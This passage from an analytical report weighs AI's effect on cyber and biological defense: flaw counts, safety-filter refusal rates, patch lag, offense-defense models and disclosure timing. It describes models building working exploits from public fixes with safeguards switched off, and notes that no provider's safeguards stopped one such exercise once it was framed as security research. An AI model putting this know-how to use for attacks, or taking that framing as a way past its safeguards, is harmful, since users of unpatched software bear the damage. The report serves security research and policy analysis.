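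False alarms take up maintainers' time, which analysts should subtract from the benefit. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). They rated six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. These results are compatible with the 94.2% figure, since Anthropic sends many reports without outside review when projects ask for them, but they show that skipping the review can leave the work to volunteers.

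Glasswing's partners, who mostly examine their own software, report far larger numbers. In the first weeks, they and Anthropic found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. By July the partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all severities, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic based this total on a survey that only some partners answered, and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate may be too high if the partners who answered were those that had found the most flaws. Neither total was published with the number of flaws fixed. Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that outsiders cannot see what companies such as Microsoft find and quietly repair in their own products.

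Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Earlier in the year, Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Anthropic noted that those 14 equaled almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. Such a comparison is much more informative than a count alone because it relates the model's work to what people were already achieving.

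In November OpenAI gave selected customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a security model that had found 81 more Firefox flaws. Mozilla rated all 81 as high severity and began releasing fixes soon after getting the reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). All 81 therefore count as confirmed, but the number fixed so far is unknown. Finding so many after the earlier repairs also suggests that one round of scanning misses some flaws. If so, a fix protects users less than it seems to, because an attacker with a similar model may find another flaw.

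The largest figure reported for GPT-6 Cyber is the least useful for measuring its benefits, because it reflects an ability that attackers would value just as much. The model reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux operating system and built working attacks for 948 of them, compared with 166 for an earlier model. OpenAI sent 304 findings to Linux developers with suggested repairs, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). That smaller number is the better starting point for estimating D.

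| Work | Latest stage with a count | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners | Confirmed | At least 129,000 |
| Anthropic's open-source scanning | Fixed | 629 |
| Mozilla with Mythos Preview | Fixed | 271 |
| GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox | Confirmed, fixes under way | 81 |

None of these counts includes installed fixes, and a fix can take much longer to reach users than to write. Evidence of prevented attacks is anecdotal. Anthropic says one partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, but that case involved a hacked email account and spoof phone calls, not a newly found software flaw.

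VulnCheck tracks which flaws attackers have used. By November it had counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, of which attackers had exploited two, and it treats this as a sign that the danger was overstated. The low number could equally mean that maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them. To estimate D, analysts would need to know what share attackers would have exploited without the fixes. If that share were also 0.45% (two of 442), the 629 open-source fixes would have prevented the exploitation of about three flaws. That could still be worth a great deal, since one flaw in a common library can expose millions of people, but we can't determine that from the number of fixes alone.

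Some of the fixes would have happened anyway. By September, Garrity had identified 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them. The model found real flaws in those cases, but finding them added nothing to D.

### How much of the gain in biology needs hazardous knowledge

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5, a general model, improved a laboratory procedure for molecular cloning, a routine way of copying DNA. In this work with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio, the model proposed changes, and scientists tried them and gave it the results for the next round. The final procedure produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA, and the scientists confirmed this in repeat experiments.

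The result shows that a model can contribute more than a literature search, but it doesn't mean biology will advance 79 times faster. Most of the gain came from a simple change in how the scientists handled the cells, and OpenAI says the improvements are specific to its setup. The extra copies help only researchers who are short of them. As in software, the other steps limit the total gain. If cloning takes five days of a 100-day project, even doing it instantly would save only 5% of the time.

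GPT-5 did all of this with harmless DNA and needed no knowledge about dangerous pathogens. But copying DNA is a general skill that an attacker might also need, and OpenAI used the same experiment to inform its assessment of biological risk. The benefit lost to safeguards therefore depends on which requests a developer blocks. A filter that blocks only questions about making certain pathogens more dangerous would mainly affect a small group of virologists and vaccine researchers. If it also blocked help with growing cells or assembling DNA, two of the core tasks in the Boston trial, it would affect much of ordinary biology.

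A developer could measure the difference by repeating the cloning experiment with its safeguards switched on and seeing how much of the 79-fold gain remained. It could do the same with vaccine research, where the restricted knowledge probably matters more.

### The cost of blocking legitimate requests

Even an accurate filter can block far more legitimate requests than malicious ones, because malicious requests are rare. If one request in 100,000 is malicious and a filter blocks 0.5% of legitimate requests, then for every 100,000 requests it blocks about 500 legitimate ones and at most one malicious one.

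Whether a filter is worthwhile depends on how much harm the malicious requests could do. If it wrongly blocks about 500 legitimate requests for every malicious one it receives, and each wrongly blocked request costs its user $2 worth of time, the filter costs about $1,000 per malicious request. That is too much to pay to stop a spam message that would do $50 of harm. But if a malicious request has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a $1 trillion catastrophe, its expected harm is $1 million, and the filter costs much less than the harm it prevents even if it catches only one such request in a hundred. Substitutes reduce both the harm prevented and the cost, because attackers can switch to an open-weight model and some legitimate users can get a good enough answer from a weaker model.

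Anthropic has published some refusal rates for filters that guard mainly against chemical, biological and similar weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported that their filter raised refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points. A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05% of such requests. Almost all ordinary requests are legitimate, so these figures approximate the rate of wrongful blocking. In the example above, the later rate would mean about 50 legitimate requests blocked for each malicious request.

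The average rate of wrongful blocks across all users doesn't show which users are affected. If 0.1% of requests concern virology, a filter that wrongly blocks 0.05% of all requests, all of them about virology, stops half of the virology requests. A virologist might find the model useless even though most users would never notice the filter. Researchers would learn much more if developers published separate rates for fields such as virology and network security.

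In cybersecurity the restrictions are deliberately broad. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work" and that it is still trying to reduce wrongful blocks in secure programming. The program gives security professionals fewer restrictions after a check. Anthropic tested three levels of access to Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 simulated attack tasks, with these results, according to The Hacker News:

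| Access | Tasks blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| General users | 50 | 0 |
| Verified defenders | 46 | Not reported |
| Verified attack testers | 0 | 34 |

Verified attack testers completed as many tasks as the model did without safeguards, so verification can restore the usefulness that safeguards take away from people who pass it. The tasks were offensive, and Anthropic meant to stop most users from doing them, so the other two rows don't measure wrongful blocking. But a defender sometimes has to demonstrate an attack to prove that a flaw is serious, and the same block would stop that work too.

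Refusals have interrupted work in both fields. Hugging Face could not use leading US models to investigate a break-in at the company, and Lee and colleagues found that closed models often refused to operate biological research software. These cases show that refusals cause losses, but not how large the losses are. Counts of blocked requests also leave out researchers who stop asking, and volunteers and students who never apply for verification. A survey of what security and biology researchers gave up or did more slowly would give a better estimate of the loss in B and D.

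### Who supplies the figures

Most of the defensive counts come from companies that sell the models. Anthropic and OpenAI gain customers when their models look good at security work, and large benefits help them justify a release. Critics can also have commercial interests. VulnCheck, for example, sells data about software flaws. The study of GitHub developers relied partly on internal data from Microsoft, which sells programming tools, though the study's results do little to promote such tools.

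Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* objects that Anthropic withholds the details and expects readers to trust its totals. Anthropic has a good reason to wait, because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. In the meantime, it publishes a hash for findings it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a string computed from a text, and it changes if the text changes. Once Anthropic reveals a flaw, outsiders can confirm that the description matches the earlier entry, though this doesn't establish that the flaw was serious.

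Even public counts can differ depending on what counts as fixed. VulnCheck put the number of fixed flaws in November at 217, while Anthropic's own total was 629. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck counted only entries that Anthropic's public list marks as fixed, while Anthropic counted every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Someone who mixed the two definitions when comparing models could get a nearly threefold difference in benefit from that alone.

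Such records tend to omit benefits that are spread thinly. A ransomware victim can report a loss to the police, but nobody reports an hour saved or a break-in that never happened. Free tools add little to sales figures, and a customer whose bank replaced a faulty program doesn't know that anything changed. A review that includes only documented benefits will therefore tend to underestimate B and D, even though counts of code and flaws exaggerate them.

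Developers could capture some of the benefit that otherwise goes unmeasured when more defenders apply for a model than they can admit at once. They could choose at random which qualified applicants get access first, and have an outside organization count the serious flaws each group fixes before the second group gets access. The difference would measure only what the model added, including fixes that were never announced.

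## How long defenders take to adopt protection

The defender adoption lag is the time between a protective capability becoming available and it protecting the people exposed. Because of this lag, a model released to everyone on the same day can help attackers before it helps defenders. An attacker benefits as soon as one attack works on one vulnerable machine. Defenders have to get access to the model, find the flaw, write a fix, test it, ship it and install it on every machine, since an attacker can look for the ones they missed.

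### The stages and how long they take

Defenders can wait months for access to a model. Anthropic's first partners had Mythos Preview in April 2026, but OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, a $1 billion program of subsidized access, training and support for essential services, dates from September 3. By then anyone could download GLM-5.3. There seem to be no public figures on how long a hospital or water company waits between applying for a model and using it.

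AI models can now find software flaws quickly, but people still have to check and report them. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox within two weeks. In May, Anthropic had yet to report 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity to maintainers.

Fixes for the high- and critical-severity flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks on average to write. By May 22, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 flaws that Anthropic had reported. The average leaves out the unfixed flaws, which include the slowest cases, so the true mean is probably longer.

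Published figures rarely separate the time spent on testing from the time spent on shipping. Mozilla puts fixes into Firefox's public code before it ships them to users. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports a median wait of 19 days between the two steps for 18 fixes from early 2026. Microsoft ships most Windows fixes monthly and only the most urgent ones sooner. Skipping tests is also risky. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, some of them in hospitals.

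Installation times vary most. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates companies' computers automatically, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of devices and forces a restart on day 11. Most organizations are slower. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 13,000 organizations and draws on a US government catalog of flaws that attackers have already exploited. According to CyberScoop, the report's median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before. The organizations fully fixed only 26% of the catalog's flaws, so the median presumably excludes the rest. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* calls the 43 days a mean, but the mean is probably higher because a few fixes take extremely long.

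The security company Qualys, which supplied data for the Verizon report, counts every copy of a flaw on every device. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that Qualys's median time from detecting a copy to closing it is nine days. This is consistent with Verizon's 43 days because an organization can fix most of its computers within days and still need weeks for the last few. 35% of all copies were still open 28 days after the flaw entered the catalog, up from 27% in 2024. The 28 days start only once the government knows that attackers are using the flaw, so they exclude any earlier exposure.

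### How quickly attackers move

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, tracks how long attackers take to exploit a flaw, counting from the release of the patch. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an estimated mean of −7 days for 2025, meaning attacks began, on average, a week before the patch came out. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

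These figures cover only the flaws that attackers exploited, which are a minority. A few long-running zero-day attacks can also pull the mean far below the typical case. If attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and one flaw 160 days before it, the mean is −7 days, even though nine of the ten patches came before the attack.

Fast patching can stop attacks that come after the patch, but not earlier ones. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software that at least two groups exploited as a zero-day and three more exploited after the patch.

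| What the figure measures | Time | Statistic | Flaws it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a fix | 2 weeks | Mean | High- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview |
| Testing and shipping | 19 days | Median | 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine |
| Closing one copy of a flaw | 9 days | Median | Flaws that attackers had already exploited |
| Patching a flaw fully | 43 days | Median | Flaws that attackers had already exploited |
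| Attackers' time to exploit | −7 days | Mean (estimate) | Flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 |

### Attacks built from published fixes

A fix also helps attackers, because the change in the code points to the flaw it repairs. They can use this information during the patch gap, the time between when outsiders can see a fix and when it reaches users. Turning a fix into an attack used to take weeks of work by scarce experts. The WannaCry malware, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, appeared 59 days after Microsoft's patch. In a 2020 Mandiant analysis of 25 flaws, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

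Xiao and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measured how much AI speeds up this work. They gave Anthropic's models 18 published fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs on web pages, and switched the safeguards off. Mythos Preview built working attacks for eight of the 18 flaws. The first took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, which is publicly available, built two. The test targeted the engine alone, without the browser's other protections, so it was easier than a real attack.

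The tests also covered 21 Windows flaws, for which Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. Mythos Preview used eight of them to take full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each, and no other model managed this with any of them. It would have finished before Windows Autopatch's usual schedule delivered the update to any device. However, an attacker needs some existing access to the machine to exploit any of the 21 flaws, and a real campaign also has to find victims and avoid detection. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 as unlikely or less likely to lead to attacks. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14, so ratings based on what human experts find difficult may now mislead defenders about what to patch first.

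In October, Epoch AI tested the full Firefox browser with GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the test, which was meant to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. The researchers gave the model a Firefox release, some simple tools and only information that was public on the day of that release. They told it to look for fixes that users did not yet have, and it worked without help for up to 48 hours. An attempt succeeded if merely visiting a web page let the attacker read a file on the visitor's computer.

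GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. A first attacker would probably have to pay part of that, while later attackers who reused the setup would pay much less. No provider's safeguards stopped the work, but the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

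The attacks on the most recent versions combined a flaw from a published fix with a second, unreported flaw. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model rediscovered the second flaw by itself in every attempt. The attacks needed both flaws, so fixing either one would have stopped them. Mozilla fixed the second flaw in Firefox 159 on October 27, which should make similar attacks harder.

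A similar effort against Google's Chrome, also costing about $100,000, failed. Better instructions or a stronger open model might have succeeded, so the failure does not show that Chrome is safe. Ament and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall. But their result shows a drawback of giving defenders a model first. Attackers with a different model can use the fixes these defenders publish as clues, so a fix can increase the danger to users until they install it.

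### What weekly updates change

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. To see how much this helps, suppose a developer publishes fixes at random times and each fix goes out in the next release. If releases are T days apart and an attack takes *a* days to build, attackers can finish an attack before the release for a fraction (T − a)/T of the fixes. Averaged over all fixes, users are vulnerable for (T − a)²/(2T) days before the release.

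| Days between releases | Time to build an attack | Fixes attackers can exploit before release | Average days vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 20 days | 29% | 1.1 |
| 28 | 2 days | 93% | 12.1 |
| 7 | 2 days | 71% | 1.8 |
| 7 | 12 hours | 93% | 3.0 |

In this simple model, faster attacks make a monthly release schedule about ten times as dangerous, and weekly releases undo most of that increase. But an attacker who needs only 12 hours can still attack before nearly every fix is released.

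The six versions in Epoch AI's experiment came out about a week apart, and GLM-5.3 broke into all of them. Weekly releases do little to speed up a fix that is still in a test version when the next release ships. Ament and colleagues therefore recommend moving fixes out of test versions sooner and keeping them private until they are ready to ship. Secrecy helps less than it used to, though, because a model can work from the finished program, as the Windows results show. After the release, users still have to install the update, which for a browser usually means restarting it.

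### Averages and the slowest devices

Browsers are close to the best case because they download updates automatically and need only a restart. KIberblick notes that router and phone updates often take weeks or months. Hospitals use medical devices whose software only the manufacturer can change, and factories may run equipment that they can stop only during planned maintenance. Xiao and colleagues name both as especially vulnerable but give no measured adoption times. Small firms may have no one responsible for installing updates.

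In volunteer-run software, the bottleneck is instead the maintainers' time. By November, maintainers had yet to reply to nearly 30% of the reports Anthropic had sent them. The Center for Internet Security cites curl as a project that closed its program for reporting flaws because it could not keep up. A volunteer's fix may also have to wait for another company's release. After wolfSSL's maintainers repair their library, for example, the makers of devices that contain it still have to ship their own updates.

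Attackers sometimes notice security fixes very quickly. KIberblick describes a case from August in which someone scanned a proposed security fix by a maintainer of the programming language OCaml ten minutes after it appeared.

An average lag can obscure the risk to the people in most danger. Suppose that 90% of devices get a fix after five days and the other 10% after 300. The median lag is five days and the mean is 34.5, but the slowest 10% account for 87% of the total time devices spend unprotected. If those devices run hospital equipment, they may account for even more of the expected harm. In Qualys's data, 9% of copies of exploited flaws, about 47 million, had no fix expected. To estimate D, the harm that defenders prevent, analysts need to know what share of devices is unprotected on each day and how much damage an attack on those devices would do.

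### Whether AI shortens the lag

The models that find flaws can also write and test fixes, so the lag may become shorter than it was in 2025. In Patch the Planet, a program OpenAI runs with the security company Trail of Bits, engineers give maintainers patches and tests along with the flaw reports. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that maintainers had accepted 37 patches by June 22, after work on 19 projects. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d'IA pour traquer les failles* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI presented Daybreak Defense Factory, a tool whose agents are meant to prepare fixes faster.

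Companies that control their own code seem to benefit most. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. The Oracle example is the closest to direct evidence of a shorter lag, but it is secondhand, and Anthropic sells the model. The only controlled comparison of repair times so far, the pilot by Biolo and colleagues, was far too small to be conclusive.

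Writing a fix takes two weeks, testing and shipping it takes 19 days, and installing it everywhere takes 43 days, for a total of 76 days. This total is rough because the figures cover different flaws and mix a mean with medians. If AI wrote every fix instantly, the total would fall by only 18%. If it also eliminated testing and shipping time, 43 days would remain.

Faster discovery can also lengthen the lag by creating a queue. A team that can install ten fixes a week keeps up when eight arrive, but if twelve arrive each week, its backlog will reach 104 after a year and a new fix will wait more than ten weeks. Something like this was already happening in 2025. Organizations closed more copies of exploited flaws than ever before, yet the backlog at day 28 was 184 million, up from 31 million three years earlier. They also fixed 30% more copies before the flaws entered the government catalog,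 but those copies made up a smaller share of the total, 12.1% instead of 16.6%.

Abbasi concludes that people can't approve fixes quickly enough and that organizations need automated systems to install them. Qualys sells security software, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the growing backlog supports it. The data end in 2025, before Mythos Preview, so we can't tell from them whether newer models have helped. Automation will probably help most with ordinary office computers and least with hospital devices that can't restart while a patient depends on them. Developers can also reduce the number of fixes needed, for example by rewriting important programs in languages that prevent common memory errors, as Xiao and colleagues suggest. Rewriting programs is also slow, though AI may speed it up.

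### Vaccines, DNA screening and ventilation

In biology, designing a defense can be quick, but testing and delivering it take far longer than in software. Scientists in China published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days. That December, the Pfizer and BioNTech vaccine became the first to win approval after a large trial. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine.

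A model that designs vaccines faster would have saved only a few days of that time. It might save much more with a less familiar pathogen, because Moderna had years of research into related viruses to build on. But trials have to follow people for weeks or months, and factories have to produce billions of doses. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder of vaccines, aims to have a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even on that schedule, an unchecked outbreak that doubles every week could grow about 20,000-fold before the vaccine is ready.

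Defenders can do much of the work of adopting DNA order screening and indoor air cleaning before an attack, because neither has to wait for the new pathogen's genome. But both spread slowly. A group of companies that make synthetic DNA agreed to screen orders in 2009, and the US government published voluntary guidance in 2010. Through 2025, no federal law required every American supplier to follow that guidance. The average is again a poor measure of protection, because an attacker can choose a company that does not screen. Ventilation improves one building at a time, and owners often keep the equipment for 15 years or more.

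Attackers in biology also need longer. Few novices in the Boston trial completed the core tasks within eight weeks. That gives defenders some time. However, a defender-first window of a few months is long enough for several browser updates but too short to test and distribute a vaccine or refit a city's buildings.

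## Models of the balance between attackers and defenders

Defenders usually take longer than attackers to act on a discovery, but a good enough AI model might help defenders enough to outweigh that delay. Researchers use offense-defense models to estimate when this happens. The inputs are what each side invests, in money, staff or AI capability, and a rule for turning the two investments into an outcome, such as the number of flaws attackers can use. The output is the offense-defense balance, which is how much attackers gain compared with defenders when both obtain the same capability or spend the same amount.

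In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that the ratio of offensive to defensive spending needed for a successful attack changes as both sides spend more, and that this growth often helps attackers first and defenders later. Some writers on military strategy instead treat the ratio as fixed, so if it takes $3 million of offense to defeat $1 million of defense, it should take $6 million to defeat $2 million.

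### Why growth can help attackers first

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software attacks, a program has a fixed number of flaws, each side finds a random share of them, and attackers can use only the flaws that defenders missed. Suppose there are 100 flaws and each side independently finds a share x. Attackers find 100x flaws, and defenders have missed a fraction 1 − x of those:

Usable flaws = 100x(1 − x)

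This gives 9 usable flaws at x = 0.1, 25 at x = 0.5 and 9 at x = 0.9. When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives attackers more to use. Once both find over half, the number of flaws found by both sides grows faster than the number found by attackers, so fewer remain usable.

In the model, if each discovery takes one unit of effort, attackers need about 1.1 units to find one usable flaw when defenders use 10 units, 2 when defenders use 50, and 10 when defenders use 90. Defenders therefore use 9, 25 and 9 times as much effort as attackers, respectively.

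Garfinkel and Dafoe also find that in ground invasions, equal increases in both sides' forces can help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, attackers need more than twice the defenders' force to break through at any of them, and only one unit of troops fits at each. If each side has one unit, the defenders spread theirs across all ten points and 0.8 of a unit gets through. With two units each, 1.2 get through, and with five each, none do. France's Maginot Line, a chain of border fortifications, left a gap along the Belgian frontier that Germany exploited in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

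This pattern occurs whenever four conditions hold: a full defense at any one point stops the attack there, defenders can afford a full defense at every point, spending less leaves gaps that attackers can exploit, and stopping the attack at every point stops it altogether.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, 4% of the missiles get through. That is 4 missiles out of 100, or 40 out of 1,000, so attackers keep gaining as both arsenals grow. The ship can't fire an unlimited number of interceptors at once, because they would get in each other's way.

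### New code, late fixes and single flaws

Real software doesn't have a fixed stock of flaws, because programmers keep adding new ones. Suppose they add ten a year to a program that has 100, and each side finds 10% of the total each year. Defenders then remove as many as programmers add. A new AI model now raises both sides' share to 50%:

| Year | Flaws in the program | Usable flaws that attackers find |
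|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 100 | 9 |
| 1 | 100 | 25 |
| 2 | 60 | 15 |
| 3 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Long run | 20 | 5 |

With the AI model, attackers find more usable flaws for the first three years and fewer afterwards. Over the first ten years they find about 90 with or without the model, but with it they find far more of them early. Defenders' long-run gain also depends on the quality of new code. If AI-written programs introduced 20 new flaws a year instead of ten, attackers would eventually find ten usable flaws a year, slightly more than before the model.

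It is unclear whether real software runs out of flaws in this way. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) found signs of depletion in the operating system OpenBSD, but a later analysis of more data found that the depletion began later and went more slowly. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chrome's open-source code and Firefox, concludes that finding and patching flaws makes it harder for attackers to find any. However, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 flaws in Firefox after earlier rounds of repairs, so at least one heavily searched program had not run out.

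Late fixes can remove the defenders' advantage. If defenders fix only half of what they find before attackers use it, the number of usable flaws becomes 100x(1 − x/2). That is 9.5 at x = 0.1, 37.5 at x = 0.5 and 49.5 at x = 0.9, so attackers gain at every level. In this model, the balance can shift toward defenders only if they fix more than half of their discoveries in time. Only about 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported had been fixed as of November 2026.

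An average is also a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who needs only one flaw. With 100 flaws, the chance that at least one is usable is over 99.9% when each side finds 90% of them, and still 63% when each finds 99%. Defenders can lower this chance by building programs in layers, so that an attack needs a flaw in each. If the 100 flaws are split evenly between two layers, the 63% falls to 15%. GLM-5.3's attacks on the latest Firefox versions, for example, needed two flaws. Most usable flaws never lead to an attack. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

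### How often two parties find the same flaw

The formula 100x(1 − x) assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both sides use similar tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws. Let r be the chance that defenders have also found a flaw that attackers know about. The number of usable flaws is then 100x(1 − r), which is 10 instead of 25 when x = 0.5 and r = 0.8. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that automated tools might increase this overlap, which would help defenders.

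A fix helps more when attackers would otherwise have found the same flaw. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Rescorla doubted that finding and patching flaws brought much long-term benefit, because attackers were unlikely to find the same ones. If attackers would have found 5% of the flaws that defenders fix, 100 fixes take about five flaws away from them, compared with about 33 if they would have found 33%.

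*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examines more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counts how many were reported by at least two independent parties. It also summarizes earlier estimates by Ozment, by Finifter and colleagues, and by the RAND Corporation.

| Estimate | Flaws | Share found more than once |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment, 2005 | Microsoft products | Just under 8% |
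| Finifter and colleagues, 2013 | Chrome | 4.6% |
| RAND, 2017 | Private collection of zero-days | 5.76% within a year, under 1% within 90 days |
| Herr and colleagues, 2017 | Chrome | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues, 2017 | Firefox | 14% |
| Herr and colleagues, 2017 | Android | 21.9% |

RAND's figure fits the model best because it measures how often the public finds a flaw that somebody is keeping secret. Most of the other studies count duplicate reports to a software maker. These studies miss some rediscoveries, because people have little reason to report a flaw after its details become public, and attackers don't report theirs. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report.

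With AI, different groups seem to find the same flaws more often. In spring 2026, maintainers of the Linux kernel wrote on Openwall's mailing list that different groups were reporting the same flaw within days, before a fix was ready. Bagnall (2026), in *Re*, a message to the same list, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security flaws in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once. This is one developer's impression, but it is well above most of the older rates.

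*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) is a controlled test of how far different AI models find the same flaws. Ten inexpensive models tried to rediscover 95 published flaws, all originally found by the AI system of AISLE, the security company where the researchers work. Each model searched four times and was told which files to examine. The best found 65 of the 95.

When the models also had background notes on the code, all ten found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11. If models with these scores had found flaws independently, the expected number in either group would have been well below one. So the independence assumption is badly wrong for models of this kind. The test probably overstates the overlap for flaws in general, though, because it includes only flaws that an AI system had already found, and it told the models where to look.

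A large overlap protects defenders only if their models are about as good as the attackers'. AISLE's own system had found the 11 flaws that all ten cheap models missed, and an attacker with a similar system could find them too. Using several models helps a little. One search by each of four leading models found 68 flaws on average, while four searches by the best model found 65.

### How long to keep a flaw secret

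Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's vendor first and publish the details later. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long that delay should be. In the model, a social planner sets a deadline for publication, and the vendor decides when to release a fix. According to *The Oracle's Gambit*, which builds on this work, the best deadline is long enough for the vendor to write a fix but short enough to make it hurry. The usual deadline is now 90 days.

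A hypothetical example shows why both extremes are costly. A fix costs the vendor $9 million divided by the number of days it takes, because faster work costs more. Users lose $10,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $100,000 a day once it is public but still unfixed. The vendor bears only a ninth of those losses, for instance through lost customers.

| Deadline | Fix released | Cost of the fix | Users' losses | Total |
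|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 90 | $0.10m | $0.90m | $1.00m |
| 30 days | Day 30 | $0.30m | $0.30m | $0.60m |
| 10 days | Day 28 | $0.32m | $1.95m | $2.26m |
| Immediate publication | Day 28 | $0.32m | $2.85m | $3.16m |

Without a deadline, the vendor is slow to fix the flaw because other people bear most of the harm. A ten-day deadline is worse than none, because the vendor still takes 28 days, which costs it less than a faster fix, and the flaw is public for the last 18.

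Keeping a flaw secret helps less when attackers can find it themselves. If AI lets them find it immediately, users lose $100,000 a day from the start. Publishing the flaw then adds no further losses, but threatening to publish it no longer pressures the vendor. The best date to release a fix moves to about day 9, while the vendor still prefers day 28. If AI also made fixes ten times cheaper, the vendor would choose day 9 without pressure, but the best date would then be day 3.

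Some open-source developers now argue that people should treat any flaw found with AI as already public and stop keeping it secret. Bagnall counters that AI also makes it easier to build an attack from a published fix, so it matters more that everyone releases the fix at the same time. These positions are compatible if developers keep the flaw secret only until they have prepared a coordinated release.

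### When published knowledge helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe ask more broadly whether publishing a piece of research helps attackers or defenders more. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. A publication that contains everything needed for an attack is more dangerous than one that requires years of other expertise. Some defensive knowledge also helps attackers, since a description of a detection system can help people avoid it.

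The same two factors apply to defenders, along with three more: how many people will work on a solution once they know about the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. All three favor defenders in software, but much less so with locks. In 2003, a researcher showed that someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out its master key, and the only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems by hand. Nuclear technology favors defenders even less, because knowing how to enrich uranium does not help people build better bunkers.

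In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse. In the debate that followed, both OpenAI and its critics borrowed arguments from the disclosure of software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe later argued that this comparison was misleading, because AI misuse often exploits social habits instead of code. For example, criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. People recognize each other by voice, and no software update can replace this habit. Detection software might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and checking every call would require surveillance. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

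Their argument applies less to models that find software flaws, because someone can repair the code. It is stronger for fraud and persuasion, so a general-purpose model can favor defenders in one use and attackers in another.

### Software flaws and human immunity

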